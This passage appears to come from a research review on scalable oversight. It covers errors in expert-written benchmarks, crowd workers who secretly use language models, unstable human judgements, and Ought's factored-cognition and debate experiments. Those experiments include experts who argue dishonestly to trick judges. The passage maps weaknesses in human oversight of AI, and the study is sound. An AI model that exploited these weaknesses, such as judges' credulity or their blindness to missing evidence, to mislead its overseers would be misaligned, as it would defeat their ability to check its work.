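*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among specialists. PhD-level researchers checked claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects, and a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the tests correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which an AI system challenged existing verdicts and they decided whose evidence was better. The first figure probably understates their accuracy on ordinary claims, because four in five of the tests were false or unsupported claims modelled on realistic mistakes. The second is partly due to the AI challengers, which grew stronger from round to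 round.

### Errors in finished datasets

Northcutt and his colleagues' figure for ImageNet came from an audit of ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged items with suspicious labels, and crowd workers then judged them. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% across the test sets, which is a minimum because nobody checked the items the algorithm hadn't flagged.

Developers have since turned to experts to write and check harder benchmarks, and auditors have found many more errors in those. FrontierMath is a set of problems that professional mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reported errors in 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed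 12. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, so a reviewer who doesn't solve it again could easily miss a wrong answer.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects, had similar problems. The research group FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of its chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence or were misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

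In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked every question in Humanity's Last Exam with outside experts, AI models and a final round of expert review. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team revised another 1,143, in some cases changing only the explanation. The experts couldn't settle the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the exam. On text questions whose wording or answer had changed, the tested models' scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. This rise is weaker evidence that the corrections were right than it appears, because the team had used AI models' answers to help find the errors.

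One of the corrections shows how hard it can be to say what counts as an error. In speculative decoding, a method for speeding up language models, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target should accept if both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 100% of the time, because the hardware rounds numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to 100%, which is right in theory, though an engineer who had watched the system run might still defend the original answer.

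Repeated review didn't prevent errors in software benchmarks either. Three engineers had separately approved each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which scores AI-written code by running tests on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers then re-examined each of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 82 of these tasks (59.4%), or at least 16% of the whole set. One task's tests rejected any solution without a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned.

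OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while panels of five engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken.

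The answers that people treated as ground truth were least reliable on the kinds of questions that are hardest to check, which is discouraging for scalable oversight. This does not show that experts are more careless than crowd workers, because experts' questions are harder, fewer people can check them, and auditors have different standards for what counts as a flaw.

Auditors increasingly rely on AI models to choose which items to check, but models can share mistakes too. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, a filter flagged any question on which at least half the models chose the same answer and it differed from the official one. An AI verifier with access to authoritative sources checked 998 of these questions. It found the official answer wrong in 238 cases but right in 653, so about two-thirds of the time many models had agreed on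 the same wrong answer. A statistical filter reported in *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) did much better, and up to 84% of the questions it flagged were flawed.

Human confirmation can also rest on very few reviews. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an AI auditor flagged 279 of 1,047 medical calculations (26.6%) as likely errors. Physicians agreed with it in all seven reviews they carried out. This is encouraging, but it would still happen about one time in twenty if they agreed with only 65% of the flags overall. None of these filters would find a mistake made by both the models and the people who wrote the answers.

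### Workers who use language models

Redundancy depends on different people answering separately, but many crowd workers now pass their tasks to a language model. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* describes an early test in which 161 workers on Prolific, a platform for academic research, summarised scientific abstracts. The researchers estimated that about a third used a language model. In a second experiment, they asked workers directly not to use one and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. The estimated share fell from 27.6% to 15.9%.

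Later estimates vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a short survey about drones to about 50 people on each of two platforms in July and August 2025. Based on clues such as pasted text, they suspected 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of those on Mechanical Turk of using a language model for at least one written answer, but they could not confirm who had. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been one person with several accounts. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* found a similar rate on Prolific, about 9% of 928 participants in mid-2025, by comparing people's keystrokes with what they submitted.

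A study that Prolific funded seems to contradict this. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as non-human, compared with about 16% of 400 on Mechanical Turk. But the study tested for software that completes a survey by itself, so a person who pasted in a chatbot's answers could be counted as human. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to join the study, objected that outsiders couldn't test Prolific's detection tool.

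Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that, of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 said they had seen responses from language models in their data. Fourteen of those 44 had noticed that different workers' answers were very similar. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors who trained AI systems lost their jobs for using AI to do that work.

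The usual controls are poor at catching workers who use language models. Xu and Malkin note that the models can pass attention checks, arguably better than people can. Checking answers one at a time may not help either, because a model's answer can be better than a worker's. In the experiment with scientific abstracts, summaries that a classifier attributed to a model kept 40% of the important terms, while the human ones kept 31%. The summaries attributed to a model were also much more alike, scoring 45.6% on a similarity measure, against 27.1% for the human ones.

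Similar answers make a majority vote less reliable, even when each answer is as accurate as a person's. Suppose five workers label each item, and some of them use the same language model, which gives them all the same answer. The model and the workers who label items themselves are each wrong 10% of the time, and the model's errors are unrelated to the workers' errors. The shares of workers using the model below roughly match the estimates above.

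| Share of workers who use the model | Error rate of a majority of five |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| 9% | 1.0% |
| One third | 3.4% |
| 80% | 9.6% |

At 80%, the requester pays for five opinions, but the result is little better than one opinion. If the model were wrong on only 2% of questions, the last error rate would fall to 1.9%. That is much lower than the error rate of one worker alone, but still about twice that of five people who did the work themselves.

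## Whether careful people converge when asked again or given more time

When crowd workers disagree about a label, one of them may have been careless. If the rest still disagree after the requester drops the careless workers, the question may be hard or have more than one defensible answer. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by collecting many more labels, asking the same people again, letting people discuss their disagreements, and telling experts to reflect before they answer.

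### Disagreements that more labels don't settle

In natural language inference, a person reads a text and judges whether a statement follows from it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), took 100 pairs of sentences from each of five datasets and showed every pair to 50 workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers answered on a slider that ran from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). After removing workers whose ratings rarely matched anyone else's, and a few unusable pairs, the researchers had 496 pairs with about 39 ratings each.

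If a pair has one right answer and people miss it by varying amounts, their ratings will form a single peak around it. A hard pair will have a wider peak, but the average of enough ratings will still be close to the right answer. Suppose instead that 60% of people read a sentence one way and rate it near 40, while the other 40% read it differently and rate it near −10. The average is 20, which hardly anyone chose. More ratings would make that average more precise, but there would still be two peaks.

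To test for this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair and fitted two models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, and the other could combine several. The second model is more flexible and can easily fit chance patterns in the ratings, so they compared how well each model predicted the ten ratings they had set aside. Most pairs needed only one peak, but where the models differed, the one with several peaks usually predicted better. In 20% of pairs, it gave a second group of raters more than a fifth of the weight. In one example, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

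Missing context might explain such splits, because someone who reads an isolated sentence has to imagine the rest. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore ran a second experiment, which they call exploratory, in which raters saw a pair of words, the full sentences containing them, or a whole paragraph. Disagreement increased with context, with the variance of the ratings rising from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The evidence that raters formed separate groups was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with words. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could spread the ratings out, but tiredness alone shouldn't divide people into separate groups. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people assume the same default meaning when they know little, and that extra detail gives them more chances to draw different conclusions.

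Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. They took most of the items from two datasets, SNLI and MNLI, choosing ones on which only three of the five original workers had agreed. The new majority label differed from the original one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

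Chance could explain changes on about this scale. Suppose opinion in the population divides 70–30 between two labels. When five people split three to two, the three will hold the minority view 30% of the time. A bigger panel fixes this problem, and some of the disagreements largely disappeared when 100 new workers answered. Three of the original five workers had decided that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the new workers said that this didn't follow. Other disagreements remained. One item describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and asks whether the person is "falling to safety". Fifty workers said yes, and fifty said that the text didn't settle it.

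Carelessness does not explain the even splits well. Workers had to pass an entry test, which about 40% failed on the SNLI and MNLI task, and Nie and colleagues kept checking them with hidden questions that had nearly unanimous answers. Those who stayed got about 92% of the hidden questions right. But the median time per item was 10 to 13 seconds, so the study shows what attentive people think at first reading, and they might have changed their minds after an hour.

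### People who answer different questions

Some researchers no longer treat such splits as errors. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" instead of "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right, but an ambiguous item may have several correct labels.

People's explanations of their labels show how this can happen. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators gave varying labels even to 12 items on which the original workers had all agreed. Their explanations showed that they were often judging different parts of the statement. With the parachute, for example, one reader might ask whether the person is coming down safely, and another whether the person is escaping from danger. In about 13% of items, people chose the same label despite understanding the text differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain*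 (2025) found that annotators who used the same type of reasoning were highly likely to choose the same label.

A more precise question would therefore remove some of the disagreement, but somebody would have to choose that question, and the choice could decide the answer. Amplification has the same problem, because whoever splits up a question also words each subquestion. Two people who word a subquestion differently may get different answers, even if everyone who replies is careful.

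### The same person asked again

Test-retest consistency is easy to measure, but few researchers measure it. According to *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology found only 56 that reported it. One practitioner interviewed for the study thought it especially important for subjective tasks, because annotators' understanding of what they are measuring changes as they work.

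People are often fairly consistent when researchers ask them to repeat a judgment. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. The correlation between different annotators' ratings was 0.69 for form, but only about 0.45 for meaning and 0.47 for the overall comparison. A small average change is weaker evidence of consistency if most ratings are at one end of the scale. Still, the results suggest that each annotator had a fairly steady view that the others only partly shared, so asking them again would not have removed most of the disagreement.

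Researchers have tested people's consistency more thoroughly on moral questions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked online participants which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. One study had 30 participants and another had 82, and each participant took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six cases, with the patients and their details reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise the cases.

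On three cases designed to be easy, participants in the larger study gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial cases, they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time (10% to 18% across both studies). Accidental selections can't explain much of this, because when a message in the larger study asked participants to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2% of the time.

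These percentages understate how inconsistent people are. The researchers counted how often each person departed from their own more common answer, so the figure can't exceed 50%. Someone who answered by coin toss on 20 occasions would average only about 41%. Someone who gives the less common answer 14% of the time will contradict themselves on about 24% of pairs of occasions, since either answer could come first.

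In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answers about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often on cases that pitted more considerations against each other. The researchers also trained a simple statistical model on each person's answers from each session, and a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were.

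Random error alone would not produce that pattern, because it would make Monday's answers differ as much from Tuesday's as from the following week's. Some people seem to have changed how they decide. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others just became more erratic. A participant who ends up using a simpler rule may have worked out what matters, or may be bored. We can't tell which from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither.

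In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave the same participants dilemmas about whether to sacrifice some people to save others three times, six to eight days apart. Boerstler and colleagues report that 8% to 20% of participants switched between saying that someone should make the sacrifice and that they should not.

Asking a person the same question several times helps when their answers vary randomly around a steady leaning. If someone gives their less common answer 14% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will match their usual one about 98% of the time. The randomly answering oracle in doubly-efficient debate represents this kind of variation well. Repetition doesn't help when someone gradually changes their mind, because the majority then depends on when they gave the five answers.

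Two people can also agree more when they answer again. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored some. Their first scores were almost uncorrelated. The second time, the correlation was 0.68, and they agreed with each other more than with their own earlier scores. This may overstate the convergence, because the researchers deliberately included texts on which the first scores were more than 50 points apart. Differences that large tend to shrink on a second attempt, because some of them were accidents. The annotators also changed their scores on texts where they had agreed at first, mostly by up to 25 points.

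### What discussion resolves

Reviewers can come to agree through discussion in at least two ways. One may point out a sentence the other overlooked, and the other then sees the mistake and changes her score. Or a junior reviewer may change his score because a senior one sounds sure. The scores agree in both cases, but only the first gives much reason to think they are better.

Scores from a single group can't distinguish between these explanations. Paritosh argued that anyone who thinks group judgements are better should compare at least two groups that work separately. If discussion brings out reasons that most people would accept, the groups should end up closer to each other than individuals do. If people defer, each group will agree within itself, but the groups may be no closer to each other than individuals are. Paritosh also warned that annotators who work alone but consult each other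 on awkward cases gradually reinterpret the instructions, so labels from the end of a project may follow different rules from those at the start.

The longest discussions in any of these studies were about philosophical arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains critiques of positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales, including how central its target was to the position and how strongly it attacked that target. Most of the underlying questions have no known right answer, but the researchers thought people could agree on whether an objection is good without agreeing on, say, whether utilitarianism is true.

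Four experts rated all 52 critiques, and two others rated some, without seeing each other's ratings. They then discussed their disagreements for seven or eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. Their instructions were not to change a rating merely because others disagreed.

Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less between any two raters. Many had come from different readings of the text, or from different views on how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Others came from bad guesses at the proportion of a critique's claims that were correct, and these were easy to fix. In one case, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. This is encouraging for debate, where a judge also has to assess arguments about questions they can't answer directly.

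Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations of the text implausible. The others were about how convincing a thought experiment was and whether the original position had already allowed for the objection. Nobody gave way in these cases, which suggests that the raters were not simply deferring to each other. But there was no second group to compare them with, and the raters had worked together on the dataset, so they may have shared assumptions that other philosophers would reject.

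One of them, Emery Cooper, also rechecked most of her ratings alone before the discussion. Her first ratings had differed from the group's final average by 0.123 on the researchers' scale. After she rechecked them, the difference was 0.077, and after the discussion the raters differed from the average by 0.058 to 0.069. The second look therefore brought her most of the way to where the group ended up. She could see AI models' ratings while she rechecked, but thought they helped much less than the rechecking itself. The true effect may be smaller, because her own final ratings are part of the average and she made many of her first ratings under an earlier version of the instructions. This is still one of the few direct signs that an expert who takes more time alone moves towards what other experts think.

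### Judging AI safety research

Some developers hope that AI systems will do much of the research needed to make later systems safe. People would then have to judge research whose value may not be clear for years. *TASTE*, short for "The AI Safety Taste Evaluation" (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), studies how well safety researchers agree on such judgements. Its benchmark tests whether AI models can predict which of two research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

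The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions about safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them. Four of them scored each set of three proposals from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs. The members of each pair discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The two pairs worked separately, which allows the kind of comparison that Paritosh recommended.

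The table shows how often researchers in one pair had the same preference as someone in the other pair. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

| Confidence of the researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, discussion did not bring the two pairs closer. It seems to have helped only when the researcher was very confident afterwards, and the evidence for that is weak. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, 30 of which involved the same researcher's preferences. Even if the comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way, so the rise from 59% could be chance. Some of the rise may also come from researchers lowering their confidence when a partner disagreed, which would leave easier cases in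 the "strong" group.

Baig and colleagues have some evidence that the discussions did more than cancel out noise. When they averaged the two partners' scores from before the discussion, agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than without averaging. Seven researchers were still strongly confident about some preferences after discussion. All seven agreed with the other pair more often on those preferences than on their initial ones, though several had fewer than five comparisons.

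They also used an AI model to classify the causes of 129 disagreements from transcripts of the discussions. About 17% arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, 6% because the text confused both, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time and better sources could probably settle many of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Settling those might require doing the research. In 21% of cases, the researchers gave different weights to qualities such as importance and novelty. For instance, one researcher ranked a proposal first because it was a simple and necessary first step, but her partner thought it lacked novelty. Each understood the other's reasons, but neither changed their ranking.

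### What the 77% figure means

The benchmark uses only the clearest of these judgements. Baig and colleagues started with pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They removed some pairs so that no proposal appeared more than ten times, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The correct answer for each pair is the proposal preferred by the researcher who scored it, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers.

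The estimate that humans match these answers 77% of the time comes from the scores of people outside the original discussion. In most pairs of proposals, the two proposals addressed different questions, so often no outsider had scored both. The researchers therefore drew a score for each proposal at random from the other discussion pair, so the two scores sometimes came from different people. They counted a match if the higher score went to the proposal in the answer key. They left out ties, so the figure covers 85 of the 92 proposal pairs.

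This method probably understates agreement a little, because one person's 3 may be another person's 4. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. The estimate also depends on which pairs they removed to limit repetition, and other choices would have given 70% to 82%. More importantly, these were pairs where someone had a strong and confident preference, and agreement on ordinary pairs was close to chance.

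A person who matches 77% of the answers may be right more or less often than that. If every pair had a right answer, and two researchers made mistakes independently and equally often, 77% agreement would mean each was right about 87% of the time. Both would be right on about 76% of pairs and both wrong on nearly 2%. But researchers who shared a mistaken fashion in research could agree just as often and be right much less often. And if some pairs have no right answer, the figure partly measures how similar the researchers' tastes are.

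The best AI model in *TASTE*, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the answers. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that the researchers could talk to each other but the models could not. A co-author agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The published schedule supports that calculation, since researchers had 90 minutes alone with each batch of 15 proposals and then 60 minutes to discuss it.

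### Order effects among philosophers

A judgement can also depend on the order in which someone considers things. Professional philosophers should be good at resisting this, because they have years of practice separating relevant differences between cases from irrelevant ones. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested them with versions of the trolley problem. In one, someone can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In another, someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a man into its path. People who read about the push first tend to judge the two cases more alike than people who read about it second.

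In a 2012 study, the order of moral cases affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is more serious than a changed verdict on one case, because people use principles to decide many others.

Their second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), tested whether reflection would help. Some participants had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider different versions of the case and different ways of describing it. This did not reduce order effects or framing effects. The study measured framing effects by describing the same outcomes of a disease outbreak as either lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on these issues did no better.

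The philosopher Regina Rini objected that the trolley problems in the earlier study are too familiar. Philosophers already know the cases and the principles behind them, so they aren't doing the same task as someone reading about them for the first time, and we may learn little about their skill with new problems from comparing the two groups. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it explains less well why philosophers' own answers depended on the order of the cases, because familiarity should have made those answers more consistent.

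A better defence is that philosophers normally form their views over months of writing papers and having colleagues criticise the drafts, not during a survey. A short delay with a reminder to think carefully is a very weak form of reflection, so a stronger form might still work. The result does count against relying on instructions to "think carefully" in an oversight scheme. Order matters in such schemes because a person who combines the answers to several subquestions has to read them in some order. The kidney studies shuffled the details of each case between sessions, so order effects may also explain part of the inconsistency in their results.

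The form of the question can also matter. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of asking people to assess the quality of work, scoring it against a list of criteria and choosing directly between alternatives. Direct comparison reached a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for scoring, and took less than half as long. The gap was smaller on a measure based on individual judgements, at 67% compared with 54%. TASTE derived its preferences from scores, so some of the disagreement among safety researchers may come from the scoring method.

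### How much time people had

None of these studies gave people anything close to unlimited time, and most allowed less than an ordinary professional would spend on an important decision.

| Study | Task | Time for one judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, larger study | Choose who gets a kidney | 5–7 seconds (median) |
| Nie and colleagues | Say whether a statement follows | 10–13 seconds (median) |
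| Baig and colleagues | Score a research proposal | about 10 minutes, including discussion |
| Cooper and colleagues | Rate a critique of an argument | 5–15 minutes for short texts, plus 8–9 minutes of meetings on average |

Even the few days per question in Christiano's essay on considered judgement are far longer than people spent in these studies. Three eight-hour working days would be more than 6,000 times as long as workers in the study by Nie and colleagues typically spent on an item, and 144 times as long as the safety researchers spent on a proposal. Claims about what people would conclude after a few days are therefore extrapolated from judgements that took minutes or less.

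Natural differences in how long people take don't help much either. In the kidney studies, slower answers were less stable, but people also slow down on difficult cases. The difficulty may have caused both the delay and the inconsistency, so the pattern doesn't show that thinking longer makes people less reliable. The AISI agenda still includes the question of whether more time for reflection helps or hurts the training of AI systems, partly because people who take longer produce fewer judgements.

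Apart from the philosophers' short delay, none of these studies randomly assigned people to different amounts of time. A more direct experiment would give the same hard questions to several separate groups and randomly assign each group an hour, a day or a week to answer them. If the groups with a week agreed with each other more than the groups with an hour did, that would be evidence that careful people converge. The evidence would be stronger if the experimenters could later check the answers.

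## Experiments that split hard questions among many people

HCH depends on the factored cognition hypothesis, which is that many people can do the work of one person thinking about a question for a week, even if the work is split into short pieces and each person sees only one. Ought (2018), a non-profit research organisation that set out to test this hypothesis, describes the pieces as small enough for people "who don't know the big picture".

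The factored cognition hypothesis goes well beyond ordinary division of labour. Engineers who design an electric car work on separate parts, but they all know they are building a car. Under the hypothesis, a hard physics problem should break down into tasks that someone could do without knowing that physics was involved. If some problems can't be broken down like this, HCH will still answer them, but perhaps less well than one person would after a week's thought.

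### Programming in ten-minute turns

In autumn 2018, 103 programmers volunteered for an experiment that Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. The first player had ten minutes to read the problem and start writing notes and code. New players then took over for ten minutes each until someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

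Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of these players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relay players started 40 problems, worked for about 48 hours in total and solved four. Even at 90 minutes per problem, one person could have solved 32 in that time.

That comparison is a little unfair to the relay. Ought (2018) counted 281 turns, or about seven per problem, and 15 of the problems had fewer than five turns. Some players also could not have solved the problems alone. On one unsolved problem, the players' answer was off by only 0.00000001.

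The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours in total without solving their problem. They had to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program kept a checklist of the digits used so far, but one faulty line failed to tick off the first digit, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. A programmer who had written the whole program might have found it fairly quickly, but each player had only ten minutes, which was hardly enough to understand the problem and the code.

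One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. This player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a task that could be done without understanding the larger problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person working alone. They had not compared the two rigorously, and players might have improved with practice. In a later comment, Goldhaber said he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

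### Reading questions split into trees

Relay players could read the whole problem and everything earlier players had left, so the main limit was time. Ought's other experiments were closer to HCH because they also limited what each person could see. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten people from AI research organisations. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Each participant saw one part of a question and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or pass subquestions on.

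A question that would take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split, so the groups finished only a few. Ought still expected that these participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. It described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and warned that the experiments had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. The 90-second limit had made people frantic, so Ought decided to replace it with a limit on how much text they could read and write.

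By 2019 Ought had also changed the task, because splitting up any interesting task required an enormous tree of subtasks and checking an answer is often easier than producing one (*What we do and why*, 2019). In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers, one honestly and the other to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts answered each of these too, and a new judge chose between their answers under the same rules.

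These trees also grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Ought then had the experts agree to explore only one branch, which made the exercise much more like a debate. Ought acknowledged that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's most carefully measured experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), used short arguments about film reviews. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, whether or not it was true. A second expert chose quotations that might undermine the argument.

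Each judge saw one step of an argument, in at most about 600 characters, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. One judge might decide whether some quotations supported a subclaim, while another decided whether the subclaims supported the main claim. The procedure accepted the main claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements, with at least four people judging each step.

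| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

A procedure that rejected every claim would have scored 51%. The split arguments scored higher, and Ought's procedure accepted very few false claims. However, Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data, and under another rule the accuracy for the split arguments fell to 55%. Ought also said the results did not show whether adding subclaims helped.

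Under the rule behind the 69% figure, a step failed if roughly the lowest estimate from its judges was below 23%, which gave sceptics something close to a veto. Averaging the estimates would have let more false claims through, because judges tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, including those where the expert knew the claim was false.

To study the mistakes, Ought used a more ordinary rule, under which the procedure accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine false claims, judges had overlooked missing evidence. For example, one claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history,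 not its politics. The second expert could object only by quoting the review, so they could not point out that nothing in the subclaims linked the reviewer's excitement to the film's politics.

Another false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats", but meant these as insults to adults. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised this, but the evidence was too scattered to fit into a 200-character quotation. True claims were also hard to support with short quotations when a reviewer conveyed an opinion over two paragraphs without ever stating it.

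Ought had doubts about the reference answer in eight of these 21 mistakes. Three claims labeled false were not necessarily false, and it was unclear whether five labeled true were actually true. This is a fairly high rate of doubtful ground truth, given that the experts had read the entire review and chosen claims they felt sure about.

Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but was brittle. Its staff wrote both the claims and the arguments knowing the purpose of the experiment, and they looked for claims that suited a tree of this size. That probably made the task easier than it would be with arbitrary claims. But allowing rebuttals in plain words might have prevented several of the mistakes.

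### Why additions were easier to divide

Prony's computers also worked without seeing the whole problem, but mathematicians had already reduced it to additions and subtractions. The theory of differences guaranteed that correct additions would produce a table correct to a known accuracy. The relay player's prime-number test was also self-contained.

Ought's participants had to work out how to divide each question as they went, and no theory guaranteed that the parts would combine into the right answer. In the example of the film banned in China, every subclaim could be true and the main claim still false. In such a case, adding people doesn't help unless someone notices that the subclaims don't establish the main claim.

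Ought first hoped that participants would find good ways of dividing questions as they tried to win. By 2019 it had decided that a few people needed to work on this full-time, preferably with a background in probability and logic. Its staff would devise the methods, and participants would carry them out. Prony's arrangement was similar, except that his mathematicians already had a method that worked.

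Large groups may be able to solve some problems without dividing them into separate pieces. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem that "does not naturally split up" into subtasks. This led to the Polymath project, which Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* credits with solving a hard puzzle about a form of noughts and crosses. Anyone could follow the whole discussion, so the project's success supports collaboration among many people, but not the stricter idea that they can work without the context.

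Ought later began splitting up the reasoning of language models. *Ought will host a factored cognition "Lab Meeting"* mentions early progress on judging the quality of evidence from randomised controlled trials. Success with language models would not show that a tree of people gives good answers.

### Predicting a researcher's verdict

Amplification also assumes that a model can learn to predict what a person would decide. *Part 2: Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a similar attempt with human forecasters. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate had been more favourable to industry than that of continental Europe. Nineteen forecasters, mostly from forecasting communities, predicted the probability she would assign to each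 claim after about 45 minutes of research.

She then spent six hours researching eight of the claims, chosen at random. The forecasters did not know which claims she would research, so they had a reason to take all of them seriously. With enough prize money, the same arrangement could cover 100 claims even if she had time to check only a few.

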